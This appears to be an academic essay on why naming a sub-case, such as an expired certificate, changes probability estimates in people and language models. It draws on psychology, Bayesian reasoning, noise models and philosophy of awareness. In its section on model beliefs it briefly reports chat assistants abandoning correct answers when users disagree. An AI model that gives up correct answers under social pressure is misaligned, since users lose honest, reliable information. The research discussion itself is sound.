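### Typical and atypical examples

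As the first section described, Sloman and colleagues found that naming the most typical cases did not raise an estimate, and naming atypical cases lowered it. If naming a case always made it more salient, and salience always added weight, naming typical cases should have raised the estimate. The drop for atypical cases also contradicts support theory, which holds that spelling out part of a description should never reduce its weight.

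Their own explanation is that people interpret categories narrowly. When people read "a disease", they think of typical diseases rather than all diseases. Naming a typical disease therefore leaves their examples unchanged, while naming atypical ones replaces better examples. In one comparison, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease".

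On this account, whether the estimate rises or falls depends on how strong the evidence is for the new examples compared with the ones they displace. An atypical example with strong evidence should raise the estimate, and Sloman and colleagues observed this too. An expired certificate could be such an example if it isn't among the first causes a judge thinks of but seems likely when mentioned. The account then comes close to unawareness, because the packed estimate rested on other causes, but the certificate replaces some of those causes instead of being added to them, as it would be under unawareness.

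In the experiment with the stuffed-animal lover, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2001) tested whether a reminder is enough to change the estimate. Before answering the packed question about pets, some participants spent a minute studying a list of words for a later memory test. The list contained either "tarantulas" or "horses". Their estimates averaged 55.1 and 55.0, almost the same as those of participants who saw no list. The average fell only when "horses" appeared in the question itself.

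It seems to matter whether an example is part of what people are judging, and having the word fresh in memory may not be enough. This counts against a simple reminder as the cause of unpacking effects, but the evidence is limited. The analysis covered only seven scenarios, and the difference between the word list and the question was less reliable across scenarios than across participants. Someone who memorises "horses" may also not think of horses as pets a minute later.

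The researchers suggested that people sometimes average the evidence for the examples in a description when they should add it up. A weak example would then lower support for the whole description. They cited an experiment about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. "Linda is a journalist" received more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second statement is true whenever the first one is.

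Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, offer a different reason why estimates sometimes fall. In six studies, they found that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already bring the details to mind easily. A longer description is harder to process, and people seem to treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. If so, when naming typical examples leaves an estimate unchanged, salience may still have raised it while the extra reading effort lowered it by about as much.

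### Similar and diverse examples

How varied the examples are also matters, regardless of how typical each one is. In four later experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones. For the Italian businessman's travels, the similar list was Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, the varied list was Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, and both ended with the same residual. The researchers used pilot studies to match the examples for typicality and the amount of support they gave.

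People gave higher estimates when a description listed diverse examples than when it listed similar ones. In a study of 131 people who judged 12 such events, the averages were 6.36 for diverse examples and 5.86 for similar ones on an 11-point scale from impossible to certain, a difference of about five percentage points. An earlier pilot study included packed descriptions, and their average fell between the other two.

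A reader who sees three eastern European cities may think the question is about eastern Europe, which would explain the lower estimate and make it correct. To check this, the researchers told 102 participants about a prediction, for instance that Maria had gone on holiday to "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". They then asked whether various facts, such as a holiday in Denmark, supported it.

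People who had read similar examples classified all the facts correctly for an average of 9.62 of the 12 predictions, compared with 10.57 for people who had read diverse examples. The difference in interpretation was significant for three of the 12 items. When the researchers reanalysed their first two studies, however, the effect of diversity was not reliably larger for those three items than for the other nine, so misreading didn't account for the result.

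The researchers had expected diverse examples to bring more of the category to mind, a form of reminding that would favour unawareness. In an experiment with 494 people, they asked for a probability and then gave participants 45 seconds to list as many members of the category as they could. Participants who had read diverse examples listed about as many members as the others, but drew them from slightly more subcategories, 2.99 on average compared with 2.76. Neither that small difference nor how easy they found it to think of further examples explained their higher estimates. This does not rule out reminding, because what people can list after an estimate may differ from what they thought of while making it.

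The last experiment used a lottery with 100 tickets, in which one person had bought every ticket numbered above 50. Participants judged how likely this person was to win with "#70, #72, #74" or any of their other tickets, or with "#57, #74, #89" or any of their other tickets. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.98 for the more diverse numbers and 3.68 for the others. Participants had just read that the person owned every ticket above 50, so they could not have been unaware of number 57. Each ticket was also equally likely to win, so no example had better evidence than another.

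The effect was modest, and the answers were ratings from "not at all probable" to "very probable", which may not correspond to percentages. No group judged the lottery without ticket numbers, so the result doesn't show whether naming tickets raised or lowered the estimate. Still, it shows that the choice of examples can affect the estimate when every case is known and equally likely.

### A named case as the start of a search

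Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, developed a model that explains both rises and falls. They point out that many questions cover too many possibilities to check one by one. In their medical example, a patient can have any combination of eight diseases, which makes 256 possibilities. They propose that people examine a limited sample, moving from one possibility to the next. The judged probability is the fraction of steps that land on possibilities fitting the question.

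The procedure is a standard statistical method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, and it works as follows:

1. The search starts at one possibility. If the question names a case, it starts there. Otherwise the starting point is random, with more common possibilities more likely to come up.
2. At each step, the searcher considers a new possibility and compares it with the current one.
3. If the new one is at least as probable, the search moves there. If it is only a quarter as probable, the search moves there one time in four and otherwise stays where it is.
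4. After a set number of steps, the searcher counts how many of them were at possibilities that fit the question.

The starting point strongly affects the answer when the search takes few steps, but with enough steps the answer is correct wherever the search starts. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated judgments about whether a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue had a gastrointestinal disease. Naming food poisoning and stomach flu, which are common, raised the estimate, because a search that starts at a probable case tends to stay there. Naming gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, which fit the symptoms less well, lowered it, because a search that starts at an improbable case moves to almost any alternative, and many alternatives are outside the category.

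An experiment with 59 online participants tested the prediction. Participants imagined that a friend could see a scene and had named one object in it, such as a pillow. They then had 20 seconds to judge how likely the scene was to contain another object beginning with a given letter, such as A. Some questions named examples before asking about any other object with that letter. Typical examples, such as an armchair, an alarm clock and an apple, raised estimates compared with naming none, while atypical ones, such as an arch, an airplane and artichokes, lowered them.

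The rise for typical objects conflicts with the finding by Sloman and colleagues that typical examples have no effect. The results may differ because the experiments used different categories. Most people can think of a typical disease at once, but few can quickly list bedroom objects that begin with A, especially under a short time limit. If that is the reason, the examples helped by supplying objects that participants would otherwise have missed.

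Two other findings fit the search model better than the simpler forms of the attention explanation. People judge an outcome more likely when a question includes implausible alternatives to it. A pull towards the ignorance prior would make the outcome seem less likely, since each extra alternative would take some probability from it. In the search model, the search starts at an implausible alternative and soon leaves it, often for the main outcome. People also tend to assign a lower probability to possibilities they thought of themselves than other people do when shown the same possibilities in a list. This difference disappeared in an experiment that specified all the alternatives. If mention alone added weight, naming some of the possibilities should still have made a difference.

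The search model lies between the two explanations because a short search can miss a possibility that the searcher knows well. Suppose someone answers the packed outage question after a dozen steps, none of which reach expired certificates. Certificates then contribute nothing to the estimate, as in the unawareness explanation. But the searcher already had a view of how probable they were and might have reached them with a few more steps. Naming them changes where the search begins without adding to what the searcher knows. The same person might another time answer the packed question after a search that does include certificates, so the correct explanation can vary from one answer to the next.

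Dasgupta and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which subadditivity decreased when people had longer to answer. In the model, a longer search gives people more chance to find the important cases without help, so naming one makes less difference.

### How a named sub-case changes a transformer's estimate

A language model can change its answer without carrying out a search like this. Training sets a transformer's parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Unless the model can look things up, the two versions of the outage question therefore differ only in the input, and everything the model has learned about certificates is available in both.

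The software first converts each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers. The longer question adds vectors for "expired", "security", "certificate" and the words of the residual. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which typically has two parts.

The first part is transformer attention, in which the weights at each position sum to one. As a simplified example, suppose the last position, where the answer will begin, draws on only two words, "outage" with a weight of 0.75 and "month" with 0.25. If "certificate" is added and takes a third of the total weight, the other two fall to 0.50 and 0.17. The answer then depends more on "certificate" and less on "outage". These weights are one way a mention can affect an answer, though they are not attention in the psychologist's sense.

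The second part of the layer processes the vector at each position separately, using patterns the model learned in training. By this stage, the vector for "certificate" may also contain information from "expired" and "outage". The layer can add related information, for example that browsers refuse to connect to a site with an expired certificate. Later positions in the text can use this information in the next layer. With the shorter question, any information about certificates has to come from general words such as "outage" and "web service".

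After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. If the researcher compares only "yes" and "no", the result depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A difference of −1.39 gives 20%, and a difference of −1.05 gives 26%, so the words about certificates need to raise the difference by only 0.34. If the model writes a percentage instead, the same process changes the probabilities of the digits it might write.

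Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a named sub-case another way to affect the estimate. A model that reads about an expired certificate will probably discuss it, and each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next. This process more closely resembles the search model, because the named case can determine where a limited piece of reasoning starts. With the packed question, the model might discuss certificates in some samples and not in others.

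These steps show that a model's estimate can rise without any new knowledge, but they don't show that the packed estimate already reflected certificates, because the parameters and the sequence of operations would be the same whether or not it did. The general word "outage" might have carried a good deal of information about certificates to the last position, in which case naming them increased that information's influence, or it might have carried almost none, in which case naming them supplied information that the packed estimate lacked.

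## Rises that neither explanation accounts for: mention as evidence, and noise

People usually mention things for a reason, but both explanations assume that the words "an expired security certificate" carry no information about this particular web service. A user who asks about expired certificates may have just ignored a renewal notice, or may know that nobody at the company handles renewals. A model whose 20% estimate already gave certificates the right weight could treat the mention as a sign of trouble and answer 26%, and it might be right to do so.

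### What a question reveals about the person asking

Psychologists call this information leakage. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that two descriptions are fully equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. If the choice of wording in the outage questions reveals something about the service, the questions aren't equivalent in this sense, and 20% and 26% can both be reasonable answers because the second is based on more information.

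Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a wording effect. Students imagined recruiting a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. They rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 after "made" and 3.42 after "missed". Other students read the same descriptions but estimated how many shots a typical player makes. Their estimates averaged 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed", as if "made" suggested that the player was better than most.

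The researchers then gave each of these estimates to a new participant, along with a description that gave both figures (40% made, 60% missed). The new participants rated the player at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed", so the inference alone reproduced much of the original difference.

In a second experiment, the wording had less effect on people who knew basketball well. This complicates the salary study, in which the list of ranges mattered less for the students' own programme. Students who knew little about lawyers' pay may have assumed that whoever wrote the questionnaire chose sensible ranges. That assumption may not explain the whole effect, but it is another reason the effect could be smaller among people who know the subject.

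Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein compared information leakage directly with attention in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. Participants chose one of six charities to receive a donation. When the menu listed the three animal charities separately and grouped the environmental ones into a single entry, 85% chose an animal charity. When the grouping was reversed, 53% did.

If listing an option separately works by drawing attention to it, the effect should reverse for unpleasant options, because thinking about those makes people less likely to choose them. The researchers found no support for this prediction. Their later studies instead suggested that people treat a menu's layout as a hint about what others usually choose. Popularity is a better reason to choose a charity than to expect an outage, so these results are only indirect evidence about probability estimates.

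### A rise that Bayes' rule requires

Suppose 10% of web services are about to let a certificate lapse. Each of these has a 56% chance of an outage next month, and each of the others has a 16% chance. The average chance is 0.1 × 56% + 0.9 × 16%, or 20%.

Suppose also that users with a lapsing certificate mention certificates in 30% of their questions about outages, while other users do so in 10%. Out of 1,000 users, we would then expect:

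| | Mention certificates | Don't mention them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate about to lapse | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No lapsing certificate | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All users | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 users who mention certificates, 30 (25%) have one that is about to lapse, compared with 10% of all users. The chance of an outage for someone who mentions certificates is therefore 0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 16%, or 26%.

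A model that reasoned this way would have known about certificates and given them the right weight from the start. Not mentioning certificates is also weak evidence against having a lapsing one. Only 70 of the 880 users who don't mention certificates have a lapsing one, so the correct answer to the shorter question is 19.2%, slightly below the overall average.

The rise depends on who tends to mention certificates. If users with a lapsing certificate were just as likely as anyone else to mention them, both questions should get 20%. If careful operators were the ones who asked about certificates, the longer question should get a lower estimate.

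A language model could learn such associations without doing the arithmetic. Writers probably mention expired certificates more often when a certificate has caused trouble, and a model trained to predict their text could learn to connect the two.

### Making the mention uninformative

One control is to tell the model that the example was chosen at random: "A computer drew this example from a list of 50 causes of outages, without using any information about the service." The draw would pick certificates one time in 50 whether or not this service had a problem with them. If the model accepts the statement, its estimate should stay at 20%, so any remaining rise needs another explanation.

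Both questions need a version of the statement, because adding it to only one might change the answer. In the shorter question, the statement could be that the computer drew a blank. Even then, the list is evidence that certificates are a recognised cause of outages, which adds little in this case but could matter for an obscure cause.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their inferences to the speaker's motives. Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners were competing, listeners no longer drew different inferences from different wordings. A language model may or may not disregard a random example as readily, which a researcher could check by asking it how likely this service is to have a certificate problem.

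Another control names the sub-case in an unrelated sentence. The prompt could ask the model to correct the spelling of a sentence about another company's expired certificate, then ask the shorter outage question. If the estimate rises by as much as before, the questioner's reasons for mentioning certificates are unlikely to be the cause.

If the rise disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the mention may have been evidence in the original question, or the sub-case may only have an effect as part of the description, as "horses" did in the experiment about pets. Lee (2006) argues that the norms of conversation apply to psychologists' questionnaires, and a reader who expects everything in a prompt to be relevant may still connect the two sentences even though they are separate.

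### How random error produces a regular bias

Costello and Watts (2012) showed in *Surprisingly Rational* that random errors need not cancel out over many answers. In their model, a judge estimates the probability of an event by recalling episodes and counting those that contain it. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, allow the episodes to be imagined, so the model also applies to future events.

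The judge misreads each episode with a small probability *d*. If the event is present in a proportion *p* of the episodes, the judge correctly counts (1 − *d*)*p* of them and wrongly counts *d*(1 − *p*) from the rest. The average estimate is the sum:

(1 − *d*)*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

The average estimate is too high for rare events, because there are more chances to count an episode by mistake than to miss one, and too low for common events. If *d* is 0.05, a true proportion of 16.7% gives an average estimate of 20%, and one of 90% gives 86%.

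Now suppose the judge separately estimates *n* parts that together make up the event and don't overlap. The true proportions of the parts add up to *p*, but each estimate brings its own *d*:

- The separate estimates add up to (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *nd*.
- The estimate for the whole is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*.
- The difference is (*n* − 1)*d*.

With three parts and a *d* of 0.05, the sum exceeds the whole by 0.10, even though the judge hasn't forgotten anything or given any part extra attention. The formula also explains why people's estimates for two complementary events usually add up to about 100%, because the sum is exactly 1 when *n* is 2 and *p* is 1.

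Noise could account for some of the results in earlier sections more easily than others. The estimates for three natural causes of death added up to 15 points more than the estimate for natural causes as a whole, which requires a *d* of 0.075. The doctors' estimates for four prognoses added up to 164%, which requires a *d* of 0.32, so the doctors would have to misread almost a third of all cases. The formula also does not explain why the total for five murder suspects should rise with more evidence against all of them. A bias tied to the form of the question can also inflate a sum, as Li and colleagues found with Jev's answers about single labels.

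### One question instead of several

The extra *d*'s come from making several estimates, but the longer outage question requires only one. In the simple model, the judge is just as likely to misread an episode when looking for "an expired certificate or any other cause" as when looking for "an outage". Both wordings have the same *p* and *d*, so both average 20% and the model predicts no rise.

Costello and Watts later dropped the assumption that every description has the same error rate. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016), they reason that deciding whether an episode fits "A or B" takes two decisions and so leaves more room for error. They give such descriptions an error rate of *d* + Δ*d*, where Δ*d* is a small increase. If rewording an event turns it into an "or" description, its average estimate therefore changes by

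Δ*d*(1 − 2*p*)

This is a rise if *p* is below one half and a fall if it is above. The extended model can produce an unpacking effect from noise alone, but probably not one as large as in the outage example. Costello and Watts found that a Δ*d* of 0.04 best fitted people's estimates about coloured shapes, and they used 0.015 to simulate another set of judgments. Those values would raise the 20% estimate to 22.7% and 21% respectively. A rise to 26% would require a Δ*d* of 0.09. The fitted values come from "and" descriptions, and Costello and Watts offer no formal measure of a description's complexity, so we can't calculate the right value for the certificate question in advance.

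More noise always pulls the average towards 50% and never past it, so noise can't explain why, in the previous section, the average estimate that the warmest day would fall on a weekday rose from 56.8% to 66.9%. A pull towards the ignorance prior can move the average past 50% or further away from it.

### Noise-like patterns in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) showed early on, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, that models' estimates break the rules of probability in much the same way as people's. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all now old, on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather in England, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half about politics and society. For each pair of events, A and B, the models separately estimated the probability of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", and each event without the other.

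The researchers combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero if the estimates are consistent. The simple noise model predicts how far each should be from zero, because every added estimate contributes a *d* and every subtracted one removes it:

| Expression that should equal zero | Average with noise |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | *d* |
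| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2*d* |

People's answers follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models. The deviations grew with the surplus of added terms and were smaller in the larger models. On its own, this is weak evidence about how a model arrives at its estimates because, as Zhu and Griffiths point out, a judge who answered 50% to everything would produce a similar pattern.

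They therefore also asked each question five times with random sampling on. Answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer to explain these patterns with the Bayesian sampler, a model of human judgment from 2020. It replaces misreading with caution about small samples. The judge imagines *N* cases, finds the event in *x* of them, and combines the result with a prior expectation that favours neither answer. This has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases with the event and β without it:

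estimate = (*x* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

Suppose a judge imagines 18 months, 3 of which contain an outage, and β is 1. The estimate is 4/20, or 20%, although 3 out of 18 is 16.7%. With 18 imagined months and a β of 1, the sampler's average estimates are the same as those of the noise model with a *d* of 0.05. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish the two models.

Like the simple noise model, the sampler predicts no rise within a single question unless the wording changes *N* or β. If the longer description were harder to think through, and the judge imagined only 5 months instead of 18, the average estimate would rise to 26%. This would happen because the judge relied more on the prior expectation, which pulls the estimate towards 50%, and not because of anything specific to the certificate.

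Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler for a theoretical reason. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to Bayesian inference about whatever process produced the text. One assumption is that the order of the items doesn't matter, which they concede may not strictly hold for the tokens in a sentence. The link to a model's probability estimates is therefore a conjecture.

A follow-up suggests that some of the inconsistency arises when a model reports its estimate. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) trained a separate network to extract probabilities from a model's embeddings, the vectors with which it represents text, while enforcing rules such as additivity. The extracted probabilities were close to the true values and more consistent than the ones the models stated. The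 closeness is more informative than the consistency, because the method enforces consistency.

Some current models are much more consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. But unlike the outage question, these questions came with written evidence about the event, and many also included every probability needed for the calculation.

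### What to rule out first

A researcher must rule out other causes before attributing the rise to unawareness or attention. The model may have interpreted the longer question differently, which a check like the one in the diversity experiments can reveal. It may also have treated the mention as evidence, so both wordings should include the random-draw statement.

A rise may also come from ordinary variation between wordings. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about logically related future events. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Violations were much rarer when the questions shared a conversation. The comparison still requires separate conversations, but some disagreement between them is normal. It therefore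 also needs a third question that is about as long as the unpacked one and names no cause, such as "an outage of any kind, for whatever reason it might happen".

Each question should also appear in several phrasings. Potash used three ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"), averaged the gap between direct and calculated answers over them, and subtracted the variation that would remain by chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps with the first phrasing, but most of GLM's turned out to be instability across phrasings, while Gemini's persisted. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gap typically varied between phrasings by 0.34 on the log-odds scale, as much as a rise from 20% to 26%. A single answer probably varies less, because Potash's gap combines several answers, but one pair of answers is still poor evidence of an unpacking effect.

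Averaging over phrasings doesn't remove a stronger pull towards 50%, because the pull is in the same direction each time. To detect it, the researcher can include events the model considers likely. If naming a sub-case merely adds noise, with a Δ*d* of 0.04, an estimate of 20% should rise to 22.7% and an estimate of 80% should fall to 77.3%. If both estimates rise, extra noise cannot be the whole cause.

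## Whether a possibility not considered is a possibility not held

Suppose a researcher has ruled out noise and misreading, and naming expired certificates still raises the model's estimate from 20% to 26%. The researcher also finds that nothing about certificates affected the original 20%, although the model can explain what happens when one expires. People who accept these findings can still disagree about whether the model was unaware of expired certificates, because "unaware" has two senses.

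### A broad sense and a strict one

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, use the broad sense, calling a possibility unforeseen if a person doesn't think of it when making a choice, even if they could have conceived of it. They suggest that someone drawing up a contract could usually add the missing possibilities given enough time, but doesn't. An uninformative remark, such as that something "might or might not happen", can then change the person's decision, which is a sign that they had left a possibility out.

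In the strict sense, people are unaware of a possibility only if they lack the concepts to think of it. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives the example of early industrialists, who knew too little science to consider a global greenhouse effect. Steele and Stefánsson prefer a broader definition, by which a person is aware of a possibility if they could factor it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Someone who forgets about health when choosing a career is then unaware of it, as the industrialists were of the greenhouse effect. The book adds that, for decision making, the line between missing concepts and absent-mindedness is far from sharp.

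The model was therefore unaware of certificates in the broad sense, because it didn't use them, but aware of them in the strict sense. Under the strict definition, the rise in its outage estimate needs another explanation, and shifted attention is the obvious candidate. The definition also determines whether the mechanics who put too few cases under "all other problems" count as unaware. Their behaviour doesn't help us choose, since Ahn and Ergin doubt that anyone can fully separate unforeseen possibilities from overlooked ones by their effects on behaviour. Schipper's contract test has the same limit, because a buyer who had never heard of lawsuits and one who had forgotten them could make the same choices.

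The word "attention" is just as ambiguous. *Now that you mention it, I wonder* (de Jager, 2009) uses it as a synonym for "awareness", meaning whether a person is considering something at all. The thesis explicitly excludes the sense in which attending to one thing means turning away from another. Its "failure of attention" is therefore close to what the unawareness explanation describes.

The unawareness explanation needs the broad sense, since a model's training text covers almost any sub-case an experimenter might name. But the broad sense is also problematic, because people can fail to think of a possibility and still have allowed for it in their estimate. Dekel and colleagues describe a commuter choosing a route to work. Construction sites, ambulances and petrol stops could all matter, and nobody thinks of them all. Which ones the commuter foresaw makes no difference if they have a good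 estimate of how long each route takes.

The average time for a hundred journeys includes the days with roadworks. Similarly, if a model has learned that services like this one fail in 20 months out of 100, that rate includes failures caused by expired certificates, even if the model never uses any information about certificates.

### Excluded by assumption

One of de Jager's examples shows how a possibility can drop out of consideration altogether. Walt is late for a job interview and can't find his keys. He has searched his pockets, the nail behind the door and the space beside the phone. Pat asks whether he left them in the car, and Walt slaps his forehead and runs outside. If Pat had asked about his pockets, he would have said that he had already looked. Walt had excluded both places, but he had evidence about the pockets and only an unnoticed assumption about the car. (The keys turn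 up in the dishwasher.)

Walt's picture was incomplete because it left out the car. The commuter's was only coarse, because the average included days with roadworks without separating them from other days. A model that adds up only hardware failures and faulty updates has left out certificates, so its picture is incomplete in the same way as Walt's.

Franke and de Jager, in *The Relevance of Awareness*, turn this idea into a calculation. They give a person a background set of probabilities that covers every possibility, and a filter that removes the ones the person isn't considering. The remaining probabilities are then scaled up until they sum to one. For an outage, this could look as follows:

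| Possibility | In the background | With certificates filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate | 7.5% | removed |
| Any other outage | 18.5% | 20% |
| No outage | 74% | 80% |

Mentioning certificates lifts the filter, and the estimate for any outage goes from 20% to 26%. Karni and Vierø's rule gave the same figures, because scaling up preserves the ratios among the remaining possibilities. But under their rule the judge has to assign certificates a probability after noticing them, while here the judge already had the 7.5% but wasn't using it.

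In Franke and de Jager's example, Bob is deciding whether to bake a cake for Alice's birthday. The cake is worth 1 to Bob if Alice likes cake, 0.5 if she doesn't, and −5 if the eggs are bad, while doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob is 60% sure that Alice likes cake and doesn't think about the eggs, baking is worth 0.8 on average. Alice then remarks that the eggs might be bad. If Bob's background probability of bad eggs is 20%, baking is now worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.36, so he shouldn't bake.

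Alice hasn't told Bob that the eggs are bad, or even that they are likely to be. *Now that you mention it* (Franke and de Jager, 2008) uses this effect to explain why people phrase suggestions as questions or with the word "might".

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the rival view that becoming aware of a possibility means learning to make finer distinctions within what one already had. On this view, no possibility is ever missing in the way Walt's car was. The model's picture of outages would already have included certificates without distinguishing them from other causes, and noticing them would not in itself be a reason to change the 20% estimate.

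### Attitudes that nobody is thinking about

The filter only works if the judge has a background probability to uncover. Philosophers have long accepted a similar idea about beliefs, that a person can hold one without thinking about it. A belief is occurrent while a person is consciously considering it, and dispositional if the person isn't considering it but would assent to it or act on it when the subject came up. In Mahtani's example, you presumably believed a minute ago that giraffes are mammals, though you weren't thinking about giraffes.

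Mahtani argues that people can have such attitudes even towards possibilities that have never occurred to them. In the shower example, the guest who hears singing thinks only of Bob and the landlord, until the singer shouts something that reveals another tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, while an old friend who has often stayed in the cosy flat would be astonished. Neither had considered another tenant, so Mahtani concludes from their different reactions that they must already have had different attitudes to the idea.

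Whether those attitudes were probabilities depends on what we want a probability to describe. If it describes how people would bet if given the chance, both guests may have had one all along. Mahtani accepts that, on this view, many standard examples of unawareness are not cases of unawareness. If it describes conscious conviction, neither guest had one.

The difference in surprise is good evidence that the guests had relevant information beforehand, but it doesn't show that they used it. Both had divided their probability equally between Bob and the landlord, although the newcomer had much more reason to allow for somebody else. A language model could likewise have relevant information about certificates that didn't affect its 20% estimate.

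Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe how information can be available for one purpose and not for another. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't believe it, that he can answer neither.

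Their solution is an access table, which lists the situations a person might face and the information available to the person in each. A model's table might show that it can use what it has learned about certificates when a question mentions them, but not when the question is only about "an outage". Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, extend this by giving each situation its own set of probabilities. The 20% and the 26% could then both be part of the model's state, each for a different question.

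Access tables suit language models because using them requires no assumptions about how the model retrieves information. But a table with a separate row for every possible wording would only list the model's answers without explaining them, so Elga and Rayo want rows broad enough to reveal a pattern. Wolfgang Schwarz considers this kind of theory promising but a crude simplification.

Elga and Rayo give as one example the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, although they have known for years how to spell "dreamt". Elga and Rayo doubt that solving it teaches people anything new. People become able to use what they already knew to answer a different question.

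### Three grades of omission

A sub-case can be missing from a model's estimate to different degrees.

| Grade | Example | Strict sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned: training taught the model nothing about it | A fault in a login tool that the company built and never described in public | Unaware | Unaware |
| Unused: the model learned about it but didn't use it for this answer | The model can explain expired certificates, but they played no part in the 20% | Aware | Unaware |
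| Underweighted: the model used it but gave it little weight | The model's written reasoning gives certificates 1 of the 20 points, then 7 once the question names them | Aware | Aware |

Sub-cases the model never learned about fit the unawareness explanation in either sense of "unawareness". They rarely matter in experiments, because researchers tend to name causes that everyone recognises. A question that names the company's private login tool also tells the model that the tool exists, so the rise in its estimate would partly be a response to new information. Underweighted sub-cases fit the attention explanation, since the model considered certificates both times and gave them more weight the second time.

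Supporters of both explanations can claim the unused grade. Certificates played no part in the model's answer until the question mentioned them, which supports unawareness. But the model already had all the information it needed about certificates, as the puzzle solvers did about "dreamt", and this supports shifted attention.

The two explanations disagree about whether 20% was too low, and the answer depends on how the model arrived at it. If the model added up the causes it happened to use, it left out the certificates' share, so 20% is too low and the unawareness explanation is correct. If it relied on how often such services fail, the 20% already includes that share, and naming certificates leads the model to count it twice. The attention explanation is then correct even though the model never considered certificates, because they were part of the estimate in the same way that roadworks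 were part of the commuter's average. A model might also start from an overall frequency and adjust it for particular causes, in which case each explanation could account for part of the rise.

We can't easily tell from a model's answers whether it left a sub-case out of its estimate. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) illustrates the problem with two simple programs that must work out whether a hidden rule swaps zeros and ones or leaves them alone. After one example, both store the correct rule and report it when asked, but only one applies it to new inputs. The other returns every input unchanged, so it fails whenever the rule is to swap. Likewise, a model that answers a direct question about certificates well has learned about them, but it may not have used them to reach its 20% estimate.

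A bad answer is also inconclusive, because a model can retain a fact and fail to use it. Wu discusses experiments in which researchers trained models on facts linking a name to a description. The models often failed when a question ran in the opposite direction, much as Jack did with 23-H, but did better when the prompt supplied the fact. The failures alone don't show that the models had lost the information.

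### Whether a model believes anything before the question

A sceptic could object that background probabilities make sense for Walt and Jack but not for a language model. Between questions, a model is a fixed set of parameters, none of which is the probability of an outage. It computes 20% for one prompt and 26% for another. If it had no estimate before either prompt, it had not assigned any share of that estimate to certificates, and there was no probability for the longer question to redistribute.

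In some experiments that Wu reviews, chat assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers after a user disagreed, and in one set of tests their performance dropped even when the user only asked for reassurance. Wu concludes that a model's first answer is not safe evidence of a settled belief, though the results don't show that models have no beliefs.

The objection would also apply to people, since few have a figure for next month's outages in mind before someone asks. Elga and Rayo consider the similar suggestion that Jack believes nothing about 23-H until he hears a question. They reply that something in his earlier state must explain how quickly he answers when someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, and that any description of that state has to specify what he can recall and when. They compare this to ordering a book, where a customer who wants it quickly needn't care whether the seller has a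 copy in stock or prints one on demand. A model that reliably produces 20% can count as having that estimate, even if it computes the number each time.

Stable answers across wordings are evidence that a model is dependable in this way. A researcher might ask for the probability of an outage, the probability of a month without one, and fair betting odds, each in a separate conversation. If the answers are close to 20%, 80% and four to one against, something lasting in the model probably produces all three, and the 26% departs from it. If paraphrases of the packed question produce anything from 10% to 35%, the model has no particular estimate that mentioning certificates could change.

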